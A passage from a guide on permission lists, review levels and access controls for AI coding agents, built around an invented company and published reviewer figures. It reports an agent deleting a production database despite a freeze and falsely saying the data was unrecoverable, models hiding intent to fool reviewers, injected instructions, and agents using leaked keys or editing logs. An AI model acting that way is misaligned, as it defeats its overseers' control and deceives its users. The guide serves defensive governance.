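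Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses, is a better guide to safety. Trębacz and colleagues report 90.3% recall on overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than its user would want, so the reviewer approved roughly one in ten of them. The test cases included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. They were synthetic because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on, and recall in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, and stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests.

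Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. OpenAI's testers were sometimes able to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect such a system ever to be fully predictable. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model might make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for those risks.

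### Figures from Anthropic and Cursor

Anthropic has a similar system called auto mode, and Cursor has one that is also called Auto-review. The table gives the closest available figures, but the companies measured different things.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | About 1% of reviewed actions | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Dangerous actions caught | 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions | 83% of 52 real overeager actions | No figure given |
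| Interruptions | About 200 times fewer stops for approval | 9 times longer between interruptions | At least one in about 7% of chats |

The interruption figures are the hardest to compare because their baselines differ. OpenAI compares Auto-review with approving every request by hand. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* compares auto mode with the previous default across all use of Claude Code, where many users had already allowed some commands. The difference between 200 and 9 therefore doesn't show which reviewer is better.

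Anthropic published its accuracy figures in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 52 overeager actions in its test are real ones from employees' sessions, which makes them more convincing than synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 17% of them, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

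Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages, and the results show that q depends partly on how many false alarms a company will accept. A quick first check missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check of everything the first had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses, but a company that wants a stricter reviewer for production systems might reasonably accept more interruptions instead.

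The results also depend heavily on the tasks. When Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute this result to the different workload.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with OpenAI's reviewer, in which the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to redirect agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the gap comes from the models doing the work rather than the reviewers.

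Many users now get these systems by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, and Cursor has made Auto-review the default for new users. A company that hasn't chosen a review level may therefore be using the software supplier's default.

### Whether an automated approval counts as review

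The argument for counting an automated check as review is that it may catch more mistakes than a tired person does. In Anthropic's own experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work. Still, a company that counts approval given by reflex as review has little reason to exclude a system that examines each request and gives reasons for its refusals.

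One argument against counting a machine's approval as oversight is that Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight requires understanding. If a machine approves an action and no person looks at it, nobody at the company has learned anything about the action.

The reviewer and the agent may also make the same mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. They still found the reviewer about as effective on code written by Codex as on code written by people, but its accuracy fell faster on model-written code when they let it use less computation.

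An automated approval may also cover less than readers of the list would assume. When an agent asks to upload a change to the billing program, a reviewer such as Auto-review considers whether the user wanted the upload and whether the destination is safe. It isn't meant to check that the program charges customers correctly. An automated code reviewer looks for such bugs, but under Anthropic's playbook its findings alone aren't enough to approve a pull request. Anthropic considers auto mode safer for most users but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

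Automated approval needs its own level because it is worth far more than no review but isn't human review, even where it catches more mistakes. Suppose a company replaces its engineers' approvals with an automated reviewer. If the list has only "reviewed" and "not reviewed", the first label would hide the change, and the second would suggest that the company had removed every check. With a separate level, outsiders can see the change and ask how well the new reviewer works. The company should also record which system it uses, what information that system receives, what question it answers and how much it missed in tests, since an update could change any of these.

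### Managing agents by exception

Some developers have already gone beyond approving individual actions. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, development at step 3 is automatic and people step in only for exceptions, while automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents act as guardrails. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. People set the overall direction and look only at exceptions.

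A company that works this way should record "automated reviewer" as its default, not "one human", even if an engineer is always available. It should also state what counts as an exception and who handles it. In OpenAI's snapshot, only three exceptions reached a person, all of them actions for which Codex had no safer alternative. Any mistakes among the 713 approvals would not have reached a person, so someone also has to sample approved actions to find them. Sampling will probably take much less staff time than reviewing every action beforehand, but the company still has to budget for it.

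## Write the entries, the exceptions and the owners

To apply the entry "Production merges: one human", staff also need to know which agents it covers, who may approve a merge, and whether the rule still holds after a change of model. An invented company that develops AI models, Larkfield, can show what a full entry looks like. Its 40 engineers work in five teams that share one coding agent.

### The fields of an entry

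The table gives Larkfield's entry for production merges and the likely result of leaving out each field.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Merge a proposed change into production code | Staff disagree about whether "merge" includes deploying |
| Agents and models | The coding agent, running the model adopted in August | A new model inherits trust that an older one earned |
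| Environment | Production repositories | Staff apply a rule meant for test systems to the live service |
| Default review level | One human | Each engineer decides how much review is enough |
| Who may approve | The code's owner, unless that person gave the agent the task | The person who wants the change approves it |
| Evidence | The whole change, the test results and the systems affected | The reviewer approves the agent's own summary |
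| Control | The repository refuses merges that lack an approval | The rule works only while everyone remembers it |
| Owner | Head of product engineering | Nobody keeps the entry current or answers for it |
| Date | Decided 1 September 2026, expires 1 March 2027 | Nobody can tell which model or tools the decision was about |
| Reopens when | The model or tools change, or a merge causes harm | Staff reconsider the rule only if someone happens to think of it |

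It is easy to leave the environment out of an entry. An agent made by Replit, a coding company, once deleted a production database. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a Replit spokesperson said afterwards that the key protection was to keep the agent strictly within a development environment, and that this had always been possible. If a company has to name the environment before it grants access, someone is more likely to notice that the agent can reach live data.

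The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. That suits a request to open a database, but the reviewer of a production merge needs to see the whole change, because a summary may leave out the fault. For high-risk actions, the framework suggests that reviewers record their reasons before they approve or refuse.

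An approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe approval as tied to one exact action, including its content, target and time. If an agent adds a line after the code's owner approves a merge, the agent needs a new approval.

The owner decides the review level and answers for it. QuickLaunch's *CIO Guide for Managing AI Identities on Campus* (2026) requires a single named employee for each agent and blames shared ownership for "ghost accounts". Corporate Compliance Insights argues for the same rule on legal grounds, saying that a regulator or court can rely on a list with a named person for each entry and a schedule of reviews, while a bare list of AI tools is only a start. Because people change jobs, Lenny Zeltser's similar template for security teams records a name and a title but ties the responsibility to the role.

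Several people can share the work an entry involves. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-writing system between the owner of the use case, a risk team, the developers and the staff who check each report. At Larkfield, the code's owner reviews the merge and an infrastructure engineer maintains the control, but only the head of product engineering can change the review level.

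### Larkfield's list

The full list has eight entries. A GPU-hour is a chip-hour on a GPU, the usual chip for training AI models.

| Action | Default review level | Who may approve | Owner | What reopens it, besides a new model or tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge into production code | One human | The code's owner | Head of product engineering | A harmful merge |
| Deploy to production | One human | The release manager on duty | Head of infrastructure | A deployment that staff have to reverse |
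| Launch a training run under 100 GPU-hours | No review | Nobody needs to | Head of research | A team reaching its weekly limit |
| Launch a training run of 100 GPU-hours or more | Two humans | A research lead and the compute manager | Head of research | Three similar deviations in six months |
| Access sensitive data | One human | The data's owner | Head of security | A leak, or a new store of sensitive data |
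| Start further agents | Automated reviewer | The reviewing system | Head of infrastructure | An update to the reviewing system |
| Change permissions | Prohibited | Nobody | Head of security | Any attempt by an agent |
| Release a model outside the company | Two humans | The head of safety and the chief executive | Chief technology officer | A serious fault in a released model |

The entries need some conditions that don't fit in the table. Each team's agents may use at most 1,000 GPU-hours a week on small runs, so that they can't split a large run into small ones. Any run that changes the reward or the training data needs two human reviewers, however small it is.

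An agent that starts another agent can't give it permissions that the first one lacks. Zeltser recommends the same limit and adds that it must also apply when an agent passes work to one that already exists. An agent that may write an email but not send it shouldn't be able to get it sent by passing it to an agent that may send email.

In a company this small, an absence can stop work. If the research lead and the compute manager are each away on 15% of working days, independently of each other, both are present on only 72% of days. Larkfield therefore names a deputy for every approver. Without deputies, engineers would probably ask for exceptions whenever an approver went on holiday.

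### Granting an exception

A deviation can make the review of an action stricter or looser. A team that wants two people to read its payment code can add a second reviewer and record the change. Looser deviations need more care. Chan and colleagues warn that a list may not reflect actual practice if the company grants exceptions too easily.

The entry's owner should decide on deviations that loosen the entry, since the owner is responsible for the consequences. If the owner's team makes the request, someone more senior should decide. At Larkfield, nobody can grant a deviation from a prohibition, so the company would have to rewrite the entry to let agents change permissions.

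Every exception that loosens a default should have an end date. The practitioner nkondratyk suggests in *The Five Fields Your AI Authorization Doc Is Missing* that even read access should lapse after 90 days. An exception should usually last only as long as the task it covers. A nine-day database migration needs a nine-day exception, perhaps with a day to spare, and a team that asks for six months is in effect asking to change the default.

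The log should let someone reconstruct the decision later. A draft technical format, limecloud's *Permission Grant*, includes limits on a permission's cost, duration, number of uses and volume of data. After someone revokes a permission, the record still has to include the permission's number, when it began and ended, who ended it and why. A company should also log who asked for an exception, the reason, how many actions the agent took under it, and anything that went wrong.

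Many deviations are never logged. An engineer who sets a coding tool to allow every Python command creates a looser exception with no end date, and the entry's owner may never hear of it. Larkfield treats these standing rules as deviations and asks engineers to report them.

Emergencies need a faster route, which the UT Austin slides call a "break-glass path" and pair with stronger identity checks, better logging and a review afterwards. When Larkfield's service is down, the manager on call can grant a deviation for up to four hours, and the entry's owner reviews it the next working day.

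Repeated requests for exceptions may mean that the default is wrong or that the owner never refuses. The reasons in the log help to show which. If people always cite a deadline, the problem is probably planning, and a looser default would only make the hurried work permanent. If they keep requesting the same harmless kind of action, the company should give that action its own entry. Larkfield reconsiders a default after three similar deviations in six months. The number is arbitrary, but without one, the owner can keep granting exceptions without asking why people need them.

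### One deviation from request to expiry

On Monday 2 November, Larkfield's safety team asks for a one-month exception that would let its agent launch 60 training runs without review. The agent has to repeat the same run with different random starting values to find out whether a worrying test result was a fluke. Each run takes 150 GPU-hours and would otherwise need two approvals, or 120 approvals in all.

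The head of research, who owns the entry, grants a narrower exception than the team wants. One research lead must approve each run, and the exception ends at 6 p.m. on 16 November. It covers at most 60 runs and 9,000 GPU-hours, names the current model, and allows only the random starting values to change. An infrastructure engineer enters these limits in the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, so the exception will end even if everyone forgets it.

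On 5 November, the agent submits a run with different training data. This is outside the deviation, so the scheduler sends the run to two people, who find that the agent has picked the wrong folder. On 11 November, Larkfield moves its coding agent to a new model. The deviation doesn't cover that model, so the runs stop for a day while the head of research checks the new agent's first few requests.

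By the time the deviation expires, the agent has completed 54 runs and used 8,100 GPU-hours. The remaining six runs go back to the normal rule of two approvals each. The next morning, the head of research records that one run crashed and wasted its 150 GPU-hours but caused no other harm.

This was the third deviation for repeated runs since September, so the entry reopens. The head of research keeps the default for large runs at two humans but adds an entry for repeats that change only the random starting values. Two people will approve the whole batch once, and the agent can then launch each run without further review. The 60 runs would have needed two approvals under that rule instead of 120.

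### Collecting entries from different teams

Many teams will have no written rule to hand over. Zeltser reports that in a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 39% of organisations described their use of AI for security work as informal, with no policy. He advises teams to start with two or three workflows and write down how they run today, not how they are meant to run.

That advice matters because managers tend to know the intended rule, which may differ from what the team does. When Larkfield compiled its list, it asked each team who had approved its agent's last ten merges. It also promised not to penalise anyone for the answer, since a team that expects to lose its agent has a reason to overstate how strict its practice is.

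Four of the five teams had an engineer read every merge. The fifth, which maintains internal tools, let its agent merge whenever the tests passed, and that team accounted for 60% of all the agent's merges. Larkfield's usual practice was therefore review by one human if it counted teams, but no review if it counted merges.

Neither count determines what the default should be, because a default is a decision about what the company wants. Larkfield set the default to "one human" for every team and let the fifth team deviate for one month while it changed its practice. During that month, a reader who saw only the default would have been wrong about most of the merges. Chan and colleagues don't define which deviations are "notable" enough to record. The share of actions that a deviation covers is a reasonable test, and Larkfield's deviation would clearly have passed it.

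Interviews won't reveal agents that nobody thinks to mention. IMDA recommends using one central system to issue and track all agent identities and their permissions. Whoever compiles the list can then compare the teams' answers with that system's records and ask about any agent that no team mentioned.

### What reopens an entry

A strict company could reopen every entry after any change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar rule for certificates that an outside body would issue. A change to an agent's technical specifications or operating environment could invalidate its certificate, and the developer would have to repeat the whole procedure. A company that adds tools every week would be doing reviews almost constantly, and owners would probably start renewing entries without reading them.

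*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a more selective method. The company records what evidence each permission depends on. When something changes, it rechecks only the permissions whose evidence is affected, and lowers, raises or keeps them. Shajari has tested this only on simulated trading, but the idea also applies to a written list.

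Evidence about an agent can be valid without applying to the agent's current work. Suppose an agent has made 500 harmless merges to a company's website, and the company then assigns it to the billing program. The record is still accurate, but it now provides little evidence about the work the agent is doing. A company that reopens its permission list only for new models would miss this problem, because the agent hasn't changed.

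Larkfield's change of model in November affected its entries differently. The company had tested its automated reviewer on requests from the old model, so it had to reopen the entry for starting agents. Humans still reviewed merges, but they had learned to spot the old model's mistakes, so the entry's owner had to check whether they were catching the new model's. The ban on changing permissions didn't depend on the model's reliability, so the head of security could confirm it in a minute.

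A new tool can let an agent do things that aren't on the list. Shajari's scheme blocks any consequential action that nobody has explicitly permitted. Larkfield follows the same rule, so an agent that gains access to the company's advertising account can't buy advertisements until someone writes an entry allowing it.

After an incident, people may disagree about whether AI caused it. The Financial Times reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 followed changes that engineers had allowed its Kiro coding tool to make, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon called it a "user error". Before a later meeting about outages, someone deleted a reference to AI's role from an internal document. If an entry reopens only when AI is to blame, a dispute like this can delay the review indefinitely. It is better to reopen the entry whenever harm follows an agent's action, and to look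 for the cause during the review.

Somebody also has to notice the event. nkondratyk recommends three to seven triggers for each agent and links them to existing routines. For example, an owner's departure should appear on HR's checklist for departing staff.

A stricter entry should also apply to approved actions that the agent hasn't yet taken. Shajari describes a trade that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. A system that checks only the original approval would still send it. Similarly, if Larkfield tightens its deployment rule at noon, a release approved that morning and scheduled for the evening needs a new approval.

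### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is the most complete of the published templates described here. It has one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. Its columns record how independently the agent may act, who is accountable, where a person can approve or undo the agent's actions, what risk remains, and what would prompt a review of the decision.

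Each row sets a separate level for each of the agent's five kinds of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. The levels run from L0, where AI plays no part, to L4, where it acts alone and a person audits the results. At L2 a person approves each action, and at L3 the agent acts alone within set limits. In a sample row about old firewall rules, which control what traffic can enter a network, the agent may switch off unused rules at L3 but delete them only at L2. The network security lead is responsible for the row.

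The security leader, such as the chief information security officer, owns the whole matrix. A row can reopen when an event listed in it occurs, when its date passes, or when the matrix's owner questions it at a regular review. A significant change of model should also reopen it. A new regulation, or a model change that affects every agent, can reopen all the rows. When a row expires, any level above L2 falls to L2 until the accountable person renews the row. The agent can keep working, but a person must approve everything it does, even reading. Zeltser intends this to be annoying enough that the accountable person renews the row promptly.

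Larkfield could benefit from this rule. Its merge entry has an expiry date, but the company hasn't decided what happens if the date passes and nobody acts. If the "no review" entry on small training runs reverted to review by one human on expiry, the owner would notice within hours.

Under Zeltser's rules, deleting something that has a backup still counts as a deletion, and the backup is a safeguard to record separately. Otherwise, he argues, any team could reclassify a dangerous action by adding a means of recovery.

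The matrix suits a single team better than a comparison between companies, because its rows are workflows and two companies are unlikely to divide their work in the same way. It also has no separate level for an automated reviewer or for two humans, although a company can describe both in the approvals column. For an AI developer, the five kinds of action would hide some important differences. For example, editing the reward in a settings file would count as a "write", like correcting a help page, because the agent can restore the old file.

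Some of the sample triggers for granting more autonomy are also weak. In the firewall row, the agent may delete rules on its own after two quarters without an outage or a wrong deletion. If it deleted 60 rules in that time, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 20, at 95% confidence. A trigger based on the number of actions would be more reliable than one based on elapsed time.

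### Templates from governments and standards bodies

Singapore's framework comes closest to an official template. IMDA introduced it in January 2026 and added case studies on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). One case study describes Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not handle the last 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes.

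Dayos is therefore stricter than Larkfield about deployments, which Larkfield's agent may carry out with one approval. The Dayos table is clear and short, but a company that copied it would have to add columns for the owner, the date and the model, which are most of the fields that keep a list current. IMDA covers some of these elsewhere in the framework, for example by recommending that permissions last only for a set time or session.

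The Australian DTA's *Standard for accountability* requires government agencies to register who is accountable for each AI use case that the DTA's policy covers. A use case is much broader than an action, so one registered owner might answer for an agent that reads files, merges code and deploys it.

NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. It proposes to cover both single agents and groups of agents. The volume on agents is last of five in the release order that NIST (2026) published in January, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027.

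## Make access controls enforce the list

Larkfield's list requires the release manager's approval for every deployment. If the company only put that rule in the agent's instructions, the agent would probably follow it most of the time, but it could still deploy without approval if it misread the rule or lost track of it in a long session. If the deployment service itself rejects any release the release manager hasn't approved, the agent can't deploy without approval even when it makes one of these mistakes.

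Access controls can't enforce the whole list. Most check who is requesting what, and none can verify that a reviewer has understood a change.

### The principles behind access control

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, describes access as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, meaning anything that can act, such as a user or a program. (Lampson's own word is "domain".) Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell holds the subject's rights over that object. Part of Larkfield's matrix might look like this:

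| | Production repository | Deployment service | Payroll database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Read, propose | Request a release | None |
| Code's owner | Read, propose, approve | None | None |
| Release manager | Read | Approve a release | None |
| Payroll manager | None | None | Read, change |

A permission list doesn't translate directly into an access control matrix, because each cell either contains a right or doesn't, and so can't express a review level such as "one human". The company has to split the action so that the agent can propose a merge, the code's owner can approve it, and the repository requires both steps.

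Lampson notes that storing the whole table is impractical because most cells are empty. Some systems keep a list of rights with each subject, and others keep a list of permitted subjects with each object. Code repositories usually do the latter. Each repository's settings show only who can use that repository, so staff have to check every system to find everything an agent can reach.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, and three of them matter most for a permission list. One is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access its job requires. An agent fixing the billing program gets write access only to that program's repository, so it can't change the website's code by mistake.

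Under denial by default, nobody has access without explicit permission. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because people notice mistakes that block access sooner than mistakes that allow it. Suppose Larkfield creates a database of customer complaints and forgets to write a rule for it. If the default is denial, the agent's first query fails and someone soon asks why. If the agent can reach everything not on an exclusion list, it can read the complaints without anyone noticing.

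Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version "separation of privilege" and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. In software development, it means that whoever writes a change can't also approve it.

### The agent's identity and credentials

A system can apply a special rule to an agent only if it can identify which requests come from that agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, therefore recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. Larkfield can then give the agent fewer rights in its repository than the engineer who runs the agent.

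Credentials work well for enforcing prohibitions and limits on which environments an agent can access. Larkfield forbids agents to change permissions, and the simplest way to enforce this is never to issue them a credential that allows it. Credentials can also enforce approval for sensitive data if the data's owner must approve each request before the system issues a credential, which allows read access to one table and expires after an hour.

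Access controls can't ensure that an agent's actions are correct. A credential for the billing repository works equally well for a correct fix and a wrong one. Some credentials also allow much more than any entry on a list. NIST warns that an API key, a password that one program uses with another, often gives anyone who holds it access to a whole service. Staff often leave such keys in settings files and logs, where an agent may find one and use it to gain access that nobody meant to give it.

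Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to set it when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. A company can start with narrow access and let the agent request more, but each request needs a reviewer.

### When an agent borrows an engineer's login

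Many coding agents run on an engineer's computer under the engineer's own account. Suppose a Larkfield engineer can approve colleagues' changes and can still read the payroll database because of an old project. An agent that runs under her account can do both, even though the list doesn't give it those permissions, because the repository and the database check only the login.

Borrowed logins also weaken the approval rule. Code-hosting services can usually stop the author of a change from approving it. But if two agents use different engineers' accounts, one can approve what the other wrote. The repository then records an engineer's approval although no person has looked at the change.

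Security researchers have known a version of this problem for decades. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own folder so that it could save usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same folder. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, and couldn't keep them separate.

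An agent with an engineer's login is in the same position whenever it reads text that someone else wrote. A customer's bug report might include an instruction to copy the payroll database to an outside address. The customer can't read that database, but the agent can, because it has the engineer's access. Hardy recommends giving a program a specific permission for each file it needs, rather than letting it rely on a general one. An agent with access to only the bug reports and one repository couldn't copy the payroll database.

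An agent with its own identity can still have too much access. Larkfield's five teams share one coding agent. If its one account had all the access the five teams need, each team could use the agent to reach the other teams' data. The agent needs a separate credential for each team, or preferably for each task.

### The sandbox

A sandbox enforces list entries that limit where the agent can make changes. If Larkfield confines the agent to a project folder, "no review" is a reasonable level for editing files there, because mistakes affect only that folder. The sandbox also blocks changes outside the folder however the agent attempts them, whether it uses the delete command or runs a script that deletes a file.

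A sandbox is much worse at enforcing entries about content. If the agent may contact the code-hosting service, a network rule that checks only the address will allow an upload of stolen passwords as well as a download. Faulty billing code can also leave the sandbox in an ordinary pull request. And if a production password is in the project folder and the network rules allow a connection to the database, the agent can log in without leaving the sandbox.

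### The agent tool's own rules

Most coding tools also have rules that allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval. These rules look most like a permission list, but their effect depends on the order in which the tool applies them.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the order for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. When Claude requests a tool, the toolkit goes through these steps:

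1. It runs any hooks, which are the company's own checking scripts. A hook can block the request, but a hook's approval doesn't override the deny and ask rules.
2. It applies the deny rules, which block a matching request in every mode. Explicit ask rules also apply before the next step.
3. It applies the permission mode. "Bypass" mode approves everything that has got this far, and another mode approves file edits in the working folder.
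4. It applies the allow rules, which approve any matching request.
5. It passes whatever is left to the company's own code, which usually asks the user. In "don't ask" mode, the toolkit refuses the request instead.

Suppose Larkfield tries to limit an agent to reading files by writing a single allow rule for that. If an engineer turns on bypass mode, the toolkit approves every other tool at step 3, before it reaches the allow rule. The engineer also can't set a stricter mode for any agents that this agent starts. Larkfield therefore has to write its prohibitions as deny rules. To deny tools by default, it can combine a short set of allow rules with "don't ask" mode.

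Amp's *How We Think About Permissions* explains that Amp, another coding agent, checks its rules in order and applies the first that matches. If a rule that allows every infrastructure command comes before one that rejects destructive ones, Amp never reaches the second rule. In Anthropic's toolkit, the deny rule would apply wherever it appeared in the list. Copying rules from one tool to another may therefore change their effect.

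Rules about commands also depend on matching text. One of Amp's examples requires approval before running any command that contains "git" followed later by "push", the words programmers use to upload changes. The rule catches several ways of writing the upload command. It would also interrupt an agent that was only saving a change with the note "fix push notifications", and it would miss an upload script whose name contained neither word. Amp observes that an agent that can't use one tool looks for another, such as a shell command to read a file.

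Tool rules are therefore useful for everyday approvals, but a prohibition also needs a credential limit or a sandbox to enforce it. Tool rules also can't enforce Larkfield's requirement that the release manager approve deployments, because the approval prompt usually goes to whoever is running the agent. They don't cover programs the company writes itself, either. UT Austin's *Authorization you build* gives the example of a university's grading program that contacts the course website directly rather than through the agent's tools, so no tool rule applies.

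### GitLab's three categories and three modes

*Agent tool governance*, by the code-hosting company GitLab, describes a beta system that administrators control centrally. GitLab sorts agent tools into read, write and delete, and an administrator sets each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny".

When an agent calls a tool, GitLab first looks for a rule for that project, then for a rule for the group the project belongs to. If neither exists, it uses the default, which allows reading and asks the user before writing or deleting. If the mode is "always ask", the agent pauses and the user sees the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. GitLab hides tools set to "always deny" from the agent. If GitLab keeps failing to look up the rules, the agent gets no tools.

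GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when nobody has set a rule for a tool. According to the default table, tools that write or delete need approval, but according to a later passage, a tool without a rule is always allowed. A company should set a rule for every important tool and test it.

A project's rule can be stricter than its group's rule but never looser. This prevents a team from quietly relaxing the company's policy, but it makes approved exceptions awkward. When Larkfield let its internal tools team merge without review for a month, it would have had to loosen the rule for the whole group and then tighten it for each of the other teams' projects. Any project created that month would have started with the looser rule.

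### Repository and deployment protections

Server-side checks are the best way to enforce the "one human" and "two humans" review levels, because they can verify who has approved an action. Larkfield's repository blocks merges that the code's owner hasn't approved, and its scheduler blocks large training runs that don't have two approvals. These checks apply whichever coding tool an engineer uses, provided that the agent can't change the settings.

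Access controls can't check how carefully the owner read the code. Under Larkfield's entry, whoever gave the agent its task also can't approve the result. A standard rule against approving one's own work doesn't enforce this if the agent has its own account, because the repository treats the agent as the author and lets the engineer who assigned the task approve the merge. Larkfield has to record that engineer's name with the change and compare it with the approver's.

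UT Austin shows how to build an approval that covers only what the reviewer saw. Applied to a deployment, the steps are:

1. The agent prepares a full description of the release, including the files, the target and the time.
2. A program computes a fingerprint of the description, a short code that would change if anyone altered any part of it.
3. The release manager reads the description and approves that fingerprint. In UT Austin's example, the approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once.
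4. Just before the release, the program computes the fingerprint again and checks that nothing else relevant has changed. If something has, it stops and asks for a new approval.
5. After the release, the program records what actually happened.

Step 4 follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should check every access and be wary of relying on an earlier check. A fifteen-minute limit would be too short for a release that Larkfield approves in the morning and schedules for the evening, but a longer one with the same final check would work.

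These protections apply only to actions that go through the protected system. An agent that holds a password for the production servers can edit the live program there without opening a pull request.

### Logs

The level "logged and sampled" depends on logs, since a reviewer can't sample actions that nobody recorded. Logs also help staff investigate attempts at prohibited actions, though they don't prevent anything.

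Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable records of a breach could replace stronger protection. They noted that few computer systems relied on such records, because a clever attacker could undo them. An agent that can edit its own logs poses a similar problem, so the company should send the logs to a system where the agent can't change or delete anything.

The logs also need to record more than commands. Ordinary security logs might show that a program deleted a file but not what the user had asked for. Booth and colleagues ask how to record both an agent's actions and its intent in a form that nobody can alter. Actions are easier to record than intent. An agent's explanation of why it acted is useful to an investigator, but it may be wrong.

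### OpenAI's internal Codex setup

OpenAI combines most of these layers for its own engineers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes parts of the configuration the company was using in May.

Administrators set some controls as requirements, which users can't override. One requirement limits Codex to a read-only sandbox mode and a mode that allows writing in approved folders. Engineers therefore can't switch to the unrestricted mode that some Codex users had chosen to avoid approval prompts.

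The published requirements also cover the network. Codex can contact OpenAI's own sites and a Microsoft login page without asking. It can't contact Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and it needs approval for unfamiliar sites. Its web searches use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages.

Separate rules cover commands that run outside the sandbox. Some let Codex view and list pull requests without approval, as well as inspect programs on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Others can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. If no rule settles a request to leave the sandbox, the request can go to Auto-review.

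The Kubernetes rule allows any command that begins with "kubectl get", including one that retrieves stored passwords and keys. That command succeeds only if the login Codex is using has the right to read them, so the login's rights have to provide the limit that the command rule leaves out.

OpenAI keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected store and requires engineers to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex has its own identity in other systems, such as the code repository. It can vary Codex's configuration by team, user group or environment, which would be a convenient way to apply deviations.

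Codex's logs include users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. When security software flags something unusual on a computer, an AI system reads the relevant logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

This is a good model for the order of work: firm limits come first, then decisions about what agents may do within them without approval. But the published configuration is limited as evidence. The setting that turns on Auto-review is in an ordinary configuration file, not among the requirements, so it isn't clear whether engineers can change it. OpenAI also gives no figures for how often these controls stop a harmful action or miss one.

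### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction not to change live systems. No access control enforced that instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

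Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why it ran the command. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said that this "should never be possible".

The table matches each missing control to a remedy. The first four remedies come from UT Austin.

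| What was missing | Remedy | What Replit announced |
|---|---|---|
| The freeze was only an instruction | A check in code that rejects forbidden requests | A planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code |
| One credential reached both development and production | Separate credentials for each | Automatic separation of the two databases |
| Nobody saw the exact command before it ran | A person approves the exact change | Nothing that Fortune reported |
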